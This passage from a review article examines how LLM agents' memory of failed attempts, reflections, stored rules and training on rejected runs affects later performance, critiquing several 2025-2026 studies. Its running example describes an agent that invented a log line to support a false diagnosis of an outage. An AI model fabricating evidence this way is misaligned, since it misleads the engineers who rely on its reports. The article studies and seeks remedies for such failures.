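Frozen memory might result from difficult tasks rather than cause failure. To test this, Dixit and colleagues reran the 16 tasks with up to ten attempts each, wiping the memory before every attempt. The agent solved two tasks, both of which required examining an object under a lamp, on the first attempt, compared with 7 and 8 attempts in the logs. It never solved the other 14. The team concludes that memory did harm in the two tasks and that the other 14 were beyond the model's ability.

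The second conclusion conflicts with the team's own results table. The table lists fewer than ten original attempts for 12 of the 16 tasks, including one task with two and another with three, yet its summary row gives the number of tasks originally solved within ten attempts as zero. The zero is probably wrong. The individual counts add up to 121, the number of reflections, and an agent that kept failing would have kept writing reflections, so a count of two suggests that the agent succeeded.

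If so, the agent originally solved at least 12 tasks within ten attempts with supposedly false reflections in memory, but it solved only two without them. That doesn't prove that the reflections helped, because the model or its settings may have changed between the old logs and the new runs. A fair test would run both versions again, several times each. The experiment suggests that the reflections did harm in two tasks and gives little evidence about the other 14.

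### Failure signals extracted by a program

Dixit and colleagues then tried to prevent false reflections. They first made the agent quote the failed step before explaining it, but it solved the same two tasks as it had without memory. In their second remedy, a program finds the failures in the trajectory instead of the agent. It lists every action for which the game returned "Nothing happens" and every action the agent repeated in a loop. For example, a failed attempt to put the mug in the coffee machine would appear with the game's response. The model receives this list and the task statement, explains each failure in a sentence and writes a new plan.

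With this remedy, 134 of 156 reflections (86%) named the right object, and the average RRR fell from 0.64 to 0.10. But the agent solved only three of the 16 tasks, one more than before. In that additional task, it had been searching for a lamp according to the layout of a different room. Once it had the list of failed actions, it looked for another lamp and finished.

The rise to 86% is weak evidence of better diagnosis, because the prompt now contained the object's name and an instruction to name exact objects. A model could copy the word "mug" and still misdiagnose the failure. The program can detect that an action had no effect, but the model still has to guess the cause.

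A newer model, GPT-4o mini, named the right object in all 142 of its reflections without any remedy, so mistaking the whole task may be a weakness of one old model. But GPT-4o mini still solved only two of the 16 tasks and repeated itself almost as much (an average RRR of 0.53). In one task, it wrote its reflections as numbered plans and then entered lines of those plans as commands, which the game rejected for nine attempts. Both models are several generations old as of late 2026.

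Results on programming problems gave no clearer support for the remedy. Dixit and colleagues found frozen memory in four of 23 problems and, in those four, gave the agent the exact test that had failed and the type of error. The average RRR fell from 0.59 to 0.44, but only because the agent solved two of the four at the first attempt, before writing any reflections, and the team counted the RRR for those two as zero. In the other two, it rose from 0.50 to 0.75 and from 0.50 to 1. According to the team's table, the agent solved two of the four both with and without the added information, though not the same two.

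Dixit and colleagues blame pass-or-fail feedback, which leaves the agent to guess where it went wrong. They report frozen memory in 32% of household tasks, 82% of shopping-website tasks and 46% of general-knowledge questions, all of which used pass-or-fail feedback. The rate was only 17% for programming problems, where a failed test gives more detail.

The figure for questions is instead the share that the agent never answered correctly in seven attempts. The team also reports that the agent corrected a wrong answer only 5.9% of the time from one attempt to the next, and compares this with 64% for household tasks and 83% for shopping. Those two percentages match the average RRRs, so the team is comparing a correction rate with repetition rates, even though a high value is good for the first and bad for the second. Without the questions, the evidence is weak, because chance could explain the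 gap between 16 of 50 household tasks and 4 of 23 programming problems, and shopping differs from programming in much more than its feedback.

### Diagnoses that find the step but not the reason

*BenchTrace* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter test, in which a model must notice that a recorded run went wrong, find the steps where it did and correctly explain the mistake. The test draws on 1,821 runs from six kinds of task. Two language models marked the serious mistakes in each run and their causes, and a person settled their disagreements. GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B noticed that something was wrong about 94% of the time, but both completed all three parts in fewer than 30% of runs.

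Huang and colleagues also tested whether agents avoid a mistake after seeing a similar one. They gave an agent memories of earlier runs, then started it just before where the mistake had occurred in another recorded run. For mistakes confined to a single step, agents avoided 48.5% of them when the underlying model had fully understood the earlier failure and 37.3% otherwise.

Agents did worse when the model found the right step but explained it wrongly than when it missed the step. They avoided the mistake in about 21% of the first group of cases and about 40% of the second, as calculated from the published figures. Huang and colleagues suggest that wrong explanations may mislead the agent. The difference could also come from the mix of tasks, since the study observed wrong explanations as they arose instead of planting them. Still, a reviewer may trust a note because it points to the right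 step, and so accept its false reason.

### How a deleted rule can come back

In *Honest Lying*, a false reflection affects later attempts at the same task. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) use the term "error reproduction" to describe how a false rule could spread across tasks and persist even after it is deleted.

Suppose the shop's agent had stored the rule "when the order service returns errors, raise the connection limit and restart it". Months later, the certificate expires again. A colleague installs a new one, but the service reads certificates only when it starts. The agent follows its rule, the restart loads the new certificate, and the errors stop. The stored run shows a higher connection limit followed by a recovery. A model that draws lessons from this run may write a second rule that blames the pool. If an engineer later deletes the first rule,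 the run and the second rule remain.

For each new rule the system writes, Wang and colleagues express the chance of this happening as q × α × η, where q is the chance that the new rule draws on a run in which the agent had a bad rule in its context, α is the chance that the new rule is then bad too, and η is the chance that the system stores it. With values of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, one rule-writing step in ten would add a bad rule in this way. A team could lower q by setting aside runs made under a deleted rule, or η by checking new rules before storing them. The formula doesn't show that bad rules multiply over time. It also doesn't show that the old rule caused the new one, because new rules might be bad just as often when they draw on runs without a bad rule in context.

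An appendix gives evidence that this happens in practice. Wang and colleagues flagged a stored rule as bad if agents' success rate was at least five percentage points lower on test tasks where they retrieved it than on tasks where they did not. In most of the six settings they logged, new rules with a flagged ancestor were flagged more often than new rules without one, by as much as 55 percentage points.

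Wang and colleagues call this an association. Task difficulty could also explain it, since an old and a new rule about the same hard kind of task would both tend to be flagged even if both were true. The team did not compare what the old and new rules said or report how many rules were in each group, and they say they have not checked the totals against the detailed logs. The audit is therefore consistent with error reproduction, but nobody has yet traced a false statement from a deleted rule into its successor.

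### Keeping the runs and discarding the guidance

Wang and colleagues propose a remedy called Anti-Persistence, which stores what the agent did, what it observed and whether it succeeded, but no rules. When a new task arrives, the system retrieves up to five runs from similar tasks. It can pass them to the agent unchanged or have a model turn them into guidance. The model can extract useful actions or write an overall plan from successful runs, or write warnings from failed runs, with one success for contrast. After the task, the system stores the new run and discards any guidance.

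The system chooses among the four options by looking up how each performed on up to ten similar past tasks. A success counts as 1, minus 0.05 if a model had to write guidance, so written guidance has to raise the success rate by more than five percentage points to score higher. The system gives more weight to tasks that are more recent and more similar, and it adds a bonus for options with few trials so that it doesn't settle on one too early.

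The team tested three open-weight models on household chores, a simulated shopping website and science experiments. Each agent went through ten rounds of 50 practice tasks. After each round, the team froze the memory and tested the agent on separate tasks. The table gives the percentage of test tasks solved after the last round, averaged over three runs. "Stored runs" means the agent received past runs unchanged, and "stored rules" means it received lessons written after earlier tasks.

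| Model and tasks | No memory | Reflexion | Stored runs | Stored rules | Runs and rules | Anti-Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout, chores | 29.3 | 46.7 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 33.3 | 54.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout, shopping | 33.3 | 45.3 | 45.3 | 37.3 | 35.3 | 46.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout, science | 9.4 | 22.8 | 20.0 | 18.9 | 7.2 | 30.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, chores | 70.4 | 87.3 | 84.4 | 84.7 | 81.9 | 96.0 |
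| Qwen3-Coder-Next, shopping | 36.0 | 47.3 | 50.7 | 38.3 | 47.0 | 54.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, science | 27.2 | 33.9 | 43.8 | 34.0 | 36.3 | 52.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B, chores | 72.7 | 98.0 | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.3 | 97.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B, shopping | 43.3 | 50.0 | 48.0 | 45.3 | 51.3 | 53.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B, science | 44.2 | 44.5 | 51.7 | 46.7 | 56.3 | 54.1 |
| Average | 40.6 | 52.9 | 53.5 | 49.0 | 49.3 | 59.9 |

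Anti-Persistence has the highest score in seven of the nine rows. With Gemma, Reflexion did better on chores, and storing both runs and rules did better on science, but both gaps are small compared with the variation between runs. Despite its extra writing, Anti-Persistence averaged 9.3 calls to the model per task, about as many as the other three designs that store runs, rules or both (9.5 to 10.2).

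The claim in the paper's title holds best for Llama, the weakest of the three models. Adding rules to Llama's stored runs lowered its score on all three kinds of task, and its science score fell below its score without memory. For Gemma, adding rules to runs helped on shopping and science. On average, every kind of memory in the table beat having none.

Inferred guidance still helped when it was used only for the task at hand. Anti-Persistence beat stored runs alone in every row, by 6.4 percentage points on average. The main difference between them is that Anti-Persistence let a model first work out what the runs meant for that task. To test storage more directly, Wang and colleagues wrote guidance in the same way but saved it for later tasks instead of discarding it. Llama's score fell from 54.7% to 26.7% on chores and by 12.3 percentage points on shopping. Qwen's fell by 3.3 points on chores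 and 6.7 on shopping.

### Whether falsehood does the damage

Two small experiments in the paper's appendices complicate the explanation that stored rules hurt because they are false. In the first, GPT-5.5 wrote pairs of rules for 30 tasks in simulated everyday apps, one correct and one incorrect. Qwen solved 23% of the tasks without rules, 40% with the correct rules and 20% with the incorrect ones. The incorrect rules therefore lost it about one task, while the correct rules gained it about five. The experiment measured only the immediate effect, so it doesn't rule out greater harm over many rounds. But it shows that a system that discards every rule may lose more by giving up the correct ones than it gains by avoiding the incorrect ones.

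In the second experiment, GPT-5.5 checked each new shopping rule before the system stored it. This raised the score of the agent with stored rules from 38.7% to 46.0%. But Anti-Persistence's score fell from 56.0% to 44.0% when it was given the approved rules. Wang and colleagues don't report how much scores varied in either experiment, so both need repeating. If the drop holds, either GPT-5.5 approved many bad rules or sound rules also did harm, as sound lessons did in most of the memory-related failures that Lee and colleagues examined.

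Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, gave GPT-5.4 only correct material to learn from. Without memory, the model solved 19 visual puzzles that each required it to work out a rule from a few example grids. It then received the correct solutions one puzzle at a time and updated a set of written lessons after each. After ten rounds of this, it solved only 10 of the same 19 puzzles. When it wrote its lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved all 19.

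Choosing puzzles that a model has just solved exaggerates the fall in accuracy, because the model solved some of them by luck. In a fairer version with 33 puzzles and ten repeats, average accuracy dropped from 58.5% without memory to 38.5% after ten rounds. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to the rewriting, in which the model merged puzzles that needed different methods, left out the conditions under which a lesson applied, or fitted its lessons too closely to the examples it had seen.

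They then varied what GPT-5.4 could do when it updated its lessons, while the puzzles and their order stayed the same:

| What the model could do when updating | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrite old lessons | 43.2% |
| Add lessons, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, but not edit them | 64.0% |
| Add lessons, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keep the original solutions and write no lessons | 76.6% |

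The second and fourth rows differ only in whether the model saw its old lessons while writing new ones, and hiding them raised accuracy by 20 percentage points. This is better evidence than the audit by Wang and colleagues that old lessons can make new ones worse, because here the researchers controlled the exposure. But the model read the old lessons directly, whereas in error reproduction they influence new lessons through the agent's actions.

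The problem also occurred with stronger models. Zhang and colleagues let coding agents manage their own memory, including choosing what to delete. With GPT-5.5, accuracy rose from 78% without memory to a peak of 80%, then fell to 68% by the end. With Claude Sonnet 5, it rose from 40% to 58%, then fell to 48%, which was still better than without memory.

Lessons did sometimes work better than the records they came from. On the simulated everyday apps, Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 74% of tasks with one system's lessons and at most 70% with logs of past runs. Zhang and colleagues also accept that an agent's context can't hold every run, so agents will eventually need summaries of some kind. They recommend keeping the original runs as evidence and writing lessons only occasionally.

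### What happened and why it happened

These experiments support treating a record of what happened differently from an explanation of why it happened. In the connection-pool case, the record of what happened includes when the errors began, that the engineer searched for the quoted log line and found nothing, when the certificate expired, and that the errors stopped after she renewed it. "The pool was exhausted" is an explanation, and so is any reason the agent gives for having invented the line. A later agent that receives only the events can work out a cause for itself, and if it gets the cause wrong, the next investigation does not start from that mistake.

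The engineer's diagnosis is also an explanation of why the errors occurred, but it deserves more trust than the agent's because she tested it and the errors stopped. A note that gives the certificate as the cause should include that result.

Storing only events has limits. A full trajectory contains the agent's reasoning, including the invented log line, so a system has to leave the reasoning out or store it separately from the observations. Mistaken actions also remain in the record, and *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) reports that errors in stored runs spread to similar tasks when an agent retrieves those runs as examples. In the case of the second expired certificate, every event in the record is true, but together the events suggest that raising the connection limit ended the errors.

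Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Memory*, propose a compromise in which the system stores several possible explanations, each with a probability. Their example is a service that repeatedly fails to answer. An ordinary memory might record that the service is broken, and the agent would then avoid it. Their system also records that the service may be temporarily limiting requests, so the agent has a reason to try again. When new evidence of strength Δ supports an explanation with probability p, the system updates it as follows, up to a maximum of 0.99:

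p_new = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − Δ)

An explanation at 0.6 that receives evidence of strength 0.5 rises to 0.8. Evidence for a competing explanation lowers it to 0.25. In the shop's case, the memory could hold both the pool and the certificate as possible causes of order errors, and it would keep the certificate as a possibility even after the pool had caused several outages.

The formula treats each new piece of evidence as independent of the last. If the agent keeps acting on the belief that the pool is at fault and counts each apparent recovery as new evidence, three recoveries of strength 0.5 would raise the probability from 0.6 to 0.95, although none of them tested that belief. Liao and colleagues report better average results than other memory systems on long conversations and household tasks, but neither involves diagnosing a fault in a running system.

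A team that does store explanations can at least make them easier to remove by listing, for each run, the rules in the agent's context. Wang and colleagues used such lists for their audit. An engineer who deletes the rule about the connection limit could then use the lists to find the runs in which the agent followed it, and check every lesson that came from those runs.

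## Experiments on leaving failed attempts in the agent's view

Memory carries a record of a failed attempt into later runs. Within a single run, the failed command and its error message normally stay in the agent's context until the end. Companies that build agents disagree about whether to leave them there.

*Context Engineering for AI Agents* (Ji, 2025) advises developers to leave failed attempts in the agent's context. Ji, who helped build the agent Manus, argues that a model becomes less likely to try something similar when it can see the failed action and its error message. If the harness erases both and retries, the model has no evidence to adapt to. Leaving the context unchanged also saves money, because deleting an old turn stops servers from reusing the KV cache for everything after it. When Ji wrote, uncached input for Claude Sonnet cost ten times as much as cached input.

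Anthropic recommends the opposite in its guide to Claude Code. It advises users who have corrected the agent more than twice on the same issue to clear the session and start again with a more specific prompt that includes what they have learned. According to Anthropic, a clean session with a better prompt "almost always outperforms" a long one with accumulated corrections.

Both pieces of advice come from experience, without published measurements, and they disagree less than they seem to. Anthropic's restart removes the failed attempts but keeps the conclusion a person drew from them. Ji warns that models imitate the patterns in their context, and a series of failed attempts is one such pattern. In Ji's example, Manus often starts repeating similar actions when it helps review a batch of 20 résumés.

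### Adding and removing failed turns

*The Cost of Failure* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026) studied this question by editing the history of unfinished runs. (A different team proposed Anti-Persistence.) The agent ran on Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, and played the text game of household tasks that several of the memory experiments used.

The team stopped runs a quarter or half of the way through and continued each from the same point in several versions. In one version, they added one to three failed turns, each with an invalid action and the game's error message. In another, they added the same number of neutral turns, matched in length. In a third, they deleted the most recent failed turns from runs that had some. The state of the game and the number of actions left were the same in every version, so only the text differed.

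The table shows the change in success rate, in percentage points, compared with continuing from the unedited history. The first figure in each cell is for edits a quarter of the way through and the second for edits halfway.

| Edit to the history | One turn | Two turns | Three turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed turns added | −4.7 / −4.3 | −5.7 / −6.0 | −8.2 / −8.8 |
| Neutral turns added | −0.9 / −2.3 | −3.8 / −3.0 | −5.6 / −5.9 |
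| Difference between the two | −3.8 / −2.0 | −1.9 / −3.0 | −2.6 / −2.9 |
| Failed turns deleted | +2.5 / +2.0 | +20.0 / +13.6 | no result |

One failed turn therefore lowers performance by 4.3 to 4.7 points. Any extra text would cause part of that drop. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) cites earlier work in which added length lowered performance even when the addition was blank space. Subtracting the effect of the neutral turns leaves a drop of 1.9 to 3.8 points due to the content of the failures. This part doesn't clearly grow with the number of failures, and with three added turns, length alone accounts for about two-thirds of the total drop.

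When the team repeated the quarter-way edits three times, the results hardly changed. One failed turn lowered performance by 4.6 points on average, and one neutral turn by 0.9. But the repeats used the same tasks, so they don't show how much these drops would vary on other tasks.

The gains from deletion are harder to interpret because deletion also shortens the history. Adding one neutral turn lowered performance by 0.9 to 2.3 points, so the shorter history could explain much of the 2.0 to 2.5 points gained by deleting one failed turn, and all of the gain halfway through the run. The much larger gain from deleting two turns comes from a different set of runs, those with at least two failures. In some of these, the agent may have been stuck in a loop of invalid actions that the deletion broke.

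The experiment supports Anthropic's advice more than Ji's, with two qualifications. First, the researchers chose the failures they added, which may have contained little that the agent needed to know, whereas an agent can learn from its own failure that, say, a door is locked. Second, deleting the agent's own failures helped, but that comparison doesn't show whether the benefit came from removing their content or from shortening the context.

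The added failures also left the game unchanged, while a real failed attempt may change the system the agent is working on. For example, if the shop's agent had already raised the connection limit when the engineer stopped it, and the harness then hid that turn, the agent would have no record of the change.

"Failure" here means a malformed command, a program error or an action the game rejects. An invented log line triggers no error message, so the experiment doesn't measure the harm of leaving a fabricated cause in the context.

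### Why the raw correlation proves less

Before editing any histories, Wang and colleagues looked at ordinary runs. For each one, they calculated the share of the history that consisted of failures:

error token density = tokens in failed actions and their error messages / all tokens in the history

The agent succeeded in 40.1% of runs with a density of zero, 12% to 17% of those with a density between zero and 0.4, and 6.7% of those with a density of 0.4 or more. The 33-point gap between the first and last groups is far larger than the few points by which added failures lowered the success rate in the experiment.

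Much of the gap probably has other causes. Hard tasks produce more errors and are also less likely to end in success. Success also ends a run, while a stuck agent can keep making errors until it has used all 20 turns. Both effects would produce the correlation even if the agent ignored every error message in its context.

Wang and colleagues also compared runs with and without errors for a range of models on three kinds of task. Runs with errors succeeded less often in all 15 combinations of model and task, but some of the figures are hard to reconcile. On questions about charts, Claude Sonnet 4 has a success rate of 39.5% in runs with errors, 60.5% in runs without, and 79.9% overall. The overall rate can be higher than the other two because it includes runs without any tool calls, which belong to neither group. But the two lower rates add up to exactly 100%, as do the 38.9% and 61.1% for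 Gemini 3 Flash on the same task, so they may be shares of one total that ended up in a column of success rates.

The figures for household tasks, however, are consistent with each other. On these tasks, the gap between runs with and without errors ranges from 17.3 points for Gemini 3 Flash to 50.3 for Claude Sonnet 4. These gaps are still correlations, and they have the same problems as the one for Qwen3-8B.

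### Models that err more after seeing their own errors

An agent's earlier mistakes can also mislead it without any error message. Sinha, Arun and colleagues studied this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), using a task so simple that little else could go wrong. The model receives a list of common words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn it gets one word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and answers with the new total.

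The researchers then replaced the model's earlier answers with prepared ones, a chosen share of which were wrong, and measured the model's accuracy at turn 100. A turn counts as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an old mistake doesn't automatically make later turns wrong.

Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. Their explanation is that training teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way, and after many mistakes, another mistake is a likely continuation.

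Larger models handled long histories better. When the history was fully correct, models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfectly accurate at turn 100. But larger models also became less accurate as the researchers added errors to the history.

Reasoning models, which write out a long train of thought before answering, behaved differently. With thinking switched on, Qwen3 models were about as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. Prompting ordinary models to work step by step did not have this effect. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have taught the reasoning models to aim for the right answer instead of the likely continuation. The harness also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, and in the reasoning the team read, the models did not refer back to their previous answers.

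That last observation limits how far the result applies to agents. A model can do a sum from scratch in every turn, but an agent investigating an outage has to build on what it found earlier, including its mistakes.

Two simpler remedies had mixed results. Asking the model to check its previous total first helped some models early on, but the checks filled the context sooner, and accuracy then fell more sharply. Showing only the most recent turns considerably helped a 12-billion-parameter model. This method works for running totals because the next total depends only on the last one, but an investigation may need an observation from 30 steps ago.

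To see whether the effect matters outside arithmetic, the team read failed agent runs that other researchers had annotated. They estimate that something similar to self-conditioning occurred in 48% of failures on household tasks, 33% on a simulated shopping site and 20% on general research questions. These failures include some where the agent noticed a failure but blamed the wrong cause because of something it had written earlier, much like the connection-pool case. The estimates depend on the team's judgment, and nobody reran the tasks with a corrected history.

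These experiments therefore only partly settle whether current reasoning models still do worse after their own errors. In an arithmetic task, earlier errors did not lower the accuracy of one family of these models. The agent in *The Cost of Failure* belongs to the same family and did lose accuracy, but in its ordinary runs it could write at most 256 tokens per turn, which left little room for reasoning. Neither team edited the history of a current frontier model.

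### When deletion brings the failure back

If failed attempts do harm, deleting them is the obvious remedy, but the agent may then repeat them. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) measured how often this happens in six very small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion weights.

Gumaan took correct commands and put a typical mistake into each, such as a missing argument. The study then compared the model's probability p of writing the faulty command before and after the transcript showed it failing:

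G = log p(before) − log p(after)

G was negative for all six models, which means they became more likely to write the failed command. Error messages are intended to have the opposite effect. Among four candidate commands, the average probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 to 0.54.

To find the reason, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that didn't show whether the command had worked. This version produced 83% of the effect. The models were mostly copying the command because it was in their context, and the error message made little difference. Adding an instruction not to repeat failed commands did not help.

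In complete runs, deleting the failed command and retrying made exact repeats 2.6 times as common and did not increase the number of tasks the agent completed. Gumaan attributes the repeats to deletion restoring the context in which the agent made the mistake. An agent that always picks the most likely next word will then make the same mistake again, while one that picks with some randomness might avoid it, but only by chance.

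Replacing the failed command with a short description worked better. For example, the harness might write that an attempt to create a calendar event failed because one argument had the wrong format. Using descriptions removed 76% of the increase in the log-probability of the failed command, and the models almost never repeated the command word for word.

These models are tiny by current standards, and within each family the larger model copied less. If the trend is extended in a straight line, the effect disappears at about 38 billion weights, but that estimate ranges from 20 to 79 billion when one model is left out at a time, and Gumaan advises against relying on it. The main measurement also uses commands that the models would not have chosen themselves, so part of the rise in probability may come from showing the model a new idea.

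Still, the result helps explain why a restart might work when deletion alone does not. Anthropic tells users to begin the new session with a better prompt, so the agent doesn't get the same context twice.

### Showing a lesson only when its failure occurs

The same choice arises for lessons from earlier runs, which a harness usually puts in the context at the start of a task and leaves there. In *Sentry*, a Stanford study, Ji, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the start of a task is the right time to show them. Most of the experiments used Qwen3.5-9B, a small model with 9 billion weights.

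The team began with ACE, an existing method that writes a playbook of advice from past tasks and keeps it in the agent's view. After the agent had built its playbook on 50 tasks, the team tested it on 50 others. Removing the lessons about failures raised the average reward on the simulated shopping site from 0.335 to 0.391. On a test with recorded websites, the share of steps completed rose from 0.562 to 0.643.

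One agent with such lessons in view found a product that matched the request, but kept comparing alternatives and never bought anything. Broadening a search is sound advice, but only after several empty results. If the advice is always in view, the agent has to decide at every step whether it applies, and a small model often decides wrongly.

Sentry, the system that the team built instead, keeps its lessons outside the agent's context. It works in four stages:

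1. At each step, Sentry checks whether the agent's proposed action is valid, and if it isn't, asks the agent to rewrite it.
2. If the action is valid, a language model reads the last five rounds of reasoning, action and observation. It looks for loops, stalled progress and claims that the observations don't support.
3. If it finds such a failure, Sentry retrieves up to five lessons about the same type of failure. It shows them to the agent along with a diagnosis and some general advice.
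4. After up to ten more rounds, a language model that cannot see the task's score judges whether the failure has stopped. Sentry stores a new lesson only if it has.

Ji and colleagues gave several versions of Sentry the same playbook to separate the effects of timing from those of content. All versions could detect and repair failures.

| Use of the playbook | Shopping site, average reward | Recorded websites, share of steps completed |
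|---|---|---|
| No lessons | 0.251 | 0.533 |
| Lessons shown on a matching failure | 0.364 | 0.651 |
| The same, with the whole playbook also always in view | 0.296 | 0.599 |
| Lessons shown on a matching failure, with new ones added during the test | 0.495 | 0.729 |

In the third version, the agent still received the relevant lessons at the right moment, but keeping all of them in view the rest of the time removed more than half of their benefit on the shopping site. Some of that loss may come from length alone, as with the neutral turns in *The Cost of Failure*. No version tested this by replacing the playbook with the same amount of irrelevant text.

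Checking recoveries before storing lessons also raised Sentry's score. In runs on the shopping site that started with an empty playbook, Sentry scored 0.468 with this check and 0.343 without it. When it gave guidance at regular intervals, whether or not anything had gone wrong, it scored 0.136, lower than the 0.170 the agent scored without Sentry.

The most direct test of the guidance used 200 moments when Sentry had detected a loop, a stall or unsupported reasoning. The team continued the run twice from each moment, once with the guidance and once without. The agent recovered from the failure in 60.5% of cases with guidance and 33.5% without. Its final score was better with guidance in 74 pairs of runs, the same in 101 and worse in 25.

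This comparison tests the message as a whole, so it doesn't show how much the stored lessons contributed beyond the diagnosis and general advice. Sentry's own model also judged the recoveries. Two members of the team checked 99 of its judgments and agreed with 81.8% of them.

With GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model, Sentry raised the shopping score from 0.192 for an unassisted agent to 0.531, and completion on the recorded websites from 0.550 to 0.815. The test didn't compare showing lessons on demand with keeping them always in view, and a stronger model may be better at ignoring advice that doesn't apply.

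### Storing and showing are separate choices

These results are compatible with the earlier experiments in which memory of failed runs helped, even though those agents mostly had their lessons in view from the start. Ji and colleagues also found failure lessons useful. Their agent did better with the playbook always in view than with no lessons, though that version also received matching lessons when it failed. The strongest version used the most lessons because it kept storing new ones. The pruning result is about what the agent should see while nothing is going wrong, and it offers little evidence about what to keep on file.

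Lee and colleagues also used a different model and a different prompt, whose warnings may have helped the agent ignore lessons that didn't apply. Nobody has yet compared permanent and on-demand lessons on a model of that kind.

Some tools already separate what they store from what they leave in the agent's view. When Claude Code summarises part of a conversation, it keeps the original messages in the stored transcript, and Anthropic notes that Claude can still refer to them for details. A harness could do the same with failed attempts, keeping the full text on file and leaving a short description in view.

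In the connection-pool case, the file would hold the agent's whole diagnosis, including the invented log line, and the engineer's reply. For the rest of that session, the agent might see only that a search found no timeout in the logs and that the engineer refused the restart. This summary keeps the evidence that Ji of Manus wants to preserve but removes the command that Gumaan's models tended to copy. It is less certain to work for a false explanation than for a faulty command, because the agent can blame the pool again in different words.

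In the next outage, the harness could withhold the lesson "quote a log line only after finding it" until the agent quotes a line that appears in no tool result. Sentry's check for unsupported claims could in principle detect such a quote, but it covers only the last five rounds, so it might treat a line the agent found earlier as invented. A program that searched the whole trajectory would avoid that mistake. If the connection pool really had run out this time, an agent that counted the connections and reported the true figure would never see the lesson, so the lesson could not steer it away from the right answer.

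## Training a model's weights on rejected attempts

A team that trains a model on rejected attempts has to decide beforehand what the model should learn from them, because a change to the weights affects every run, whereas a harness can leave a stored lesson out of a given run.

### Why copying a failed run teaches the mistake

The simplest kind of training, fine-tuning on examples, makes a model more likely to write the text in the examples. A program goes through a recorded run and measures how probable the model finds each token that the agent wrote. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce a number called the loss:

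L = −Σ log p(token | everything before it)

A token with probability 0.1 adds 2.3 to the loss, while one with probability 0.9 adds only 0.1, so training lowers the loss by raising the probability of every token in the attempt. Because the formula doesn't include the engineer's rejection, training on the connection-pool case would make the invented log line more likely, along with the sensible commands before it.

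Teams usually avoid this problem by discarding failed runs. In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) tried to recover their useful parts. They used a public collection of about 25,000 coding-agent runs, 61% of which had failed. When they read 20 of the failed runs, they judged at most 24% of the steps to be mistakes.

### Keeping the sound steps

Their method has a second model, the critic, label the steps of each failed run. The critic, Claude 4 Sonnet, does not know whether the run succeeded. Its instructions are to work out the shortest correct solution first and then compare each step with it. A step is good if it belongs to that solution, unnecessary if it is a harmless detour, and harmful if it leads away, for instance through a wrong edit. Each step t then gets a weight w, which is 0 for harmful steps and 1 for all others:

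L = −Σₜ wₜ Σⱼ log p(token j of step t | everything before it)

Harmful steps add nothing to the loss but stay in the text the model reads, so the model can learn how the agent recovered from a mistake without learning to make it. A blog post on the same work, JetBrains Research's *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, gives the example of an agent that, against its instructions, began to fix a bug in step 4 before reproducing it. Training would exclude step 4 from the loss but keep it in the context while the model learned steps 5 to 9.

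Slinko and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight model, on different selections of runs. They then tested each trained model seven times on 500 real issues from software projects.

| Training data | Issues fixed |
|---|---|
| None | 7.0% |
| 5,000 failed runs, all steps | 28.5% |
| 5,000 failed runs without harmful steps | 29.7% |
| 5,000 failed and 5,000 successful runs, all steps | 28.5% |
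| 5,000 successful runs | 30.9% |
| 5,000 successful runs, and 5,000 failed runs without harmful steps | 32.2% |
| The same, with harmful steps also left out of the successful runs | 29.4% |

The model learned a great deal even from failed runs. JetBrains Research explains that a stronger model produced them, so the weaker one could learn how to use the tools and approach a task. Adding complete failed runs to the successful ones lowered the score from 30.9% to 28.5%, but adding them without the harmful steps raised it to 32.2%.

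The gain over discarding failed runs is therefore 1.3 percentage points, or six to seven issues. Slinko and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 2.3 points. However, two models trained on the same data with different random seeds differed by 1.1 points on average. The team repeated the training only for models that learned from failed runs alone. Leaving out harmful steps raised those models' score from 28.5% to 29.7%, which is firmer evidence that the labels help.

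A team with plenty of successful runs may not need the failed ones. The experiment used 5,000 of the collection's about 9,750 successes, and training on all of them would have been a harder comparison to beat. In the chemistry experiment by Toniato and colleagues, extra successes helped far more than failures did.

The critic was also rather inaccurate. On 444 human-labeled steps, it found only 28% of the harmful ones, and 40% of the steps it flagged as harmful were not. This might explain why leaving out steps from successful runs reduced the score, since the critic would have removed some useful ones.

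The critic judges steps by whether they lead to the fix, which creates a further problem for fault diagnosis that more accurate labels would not solve. If the cause is an expired certificate, the critic might call counting the database connections harmful, although it was a proper test of a reasonable hypothesis. It might also accept a lucky guess at the certificate as good when the supporting log line was invented. To avoid teaching fabrication, the critic would need a separate instruction to check whether the evidence for each claim appears in an earlier observation.

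*SWE-Lego* (2026) uses a program instead of a critic to search the terminal output for error messages and exclude the agent's steps that caused them. It keeps steps whose errors came from running tests or reproducing a bug, because the agent was looking for those errors. This improved the trained model by over two points. The rule takes little compute, but an invented log line produces no error message and would stay in the training data.

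### Contrasting a rejected answer with an accepted one

A team with an accepted and a rejected answer to the same request can train on the difference between them. The best-known method is direct preference optimisation (DPO). It compares the model during training with a frozen copy from before training, called the reference model. Let Δ⁺ be the change in the accepted answer's log-probability relative to the reference model, and Δ⁻ the change in the rejected answer's. The loss for one pair is

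L = −log σ(β(Δ⁺ − Δ⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

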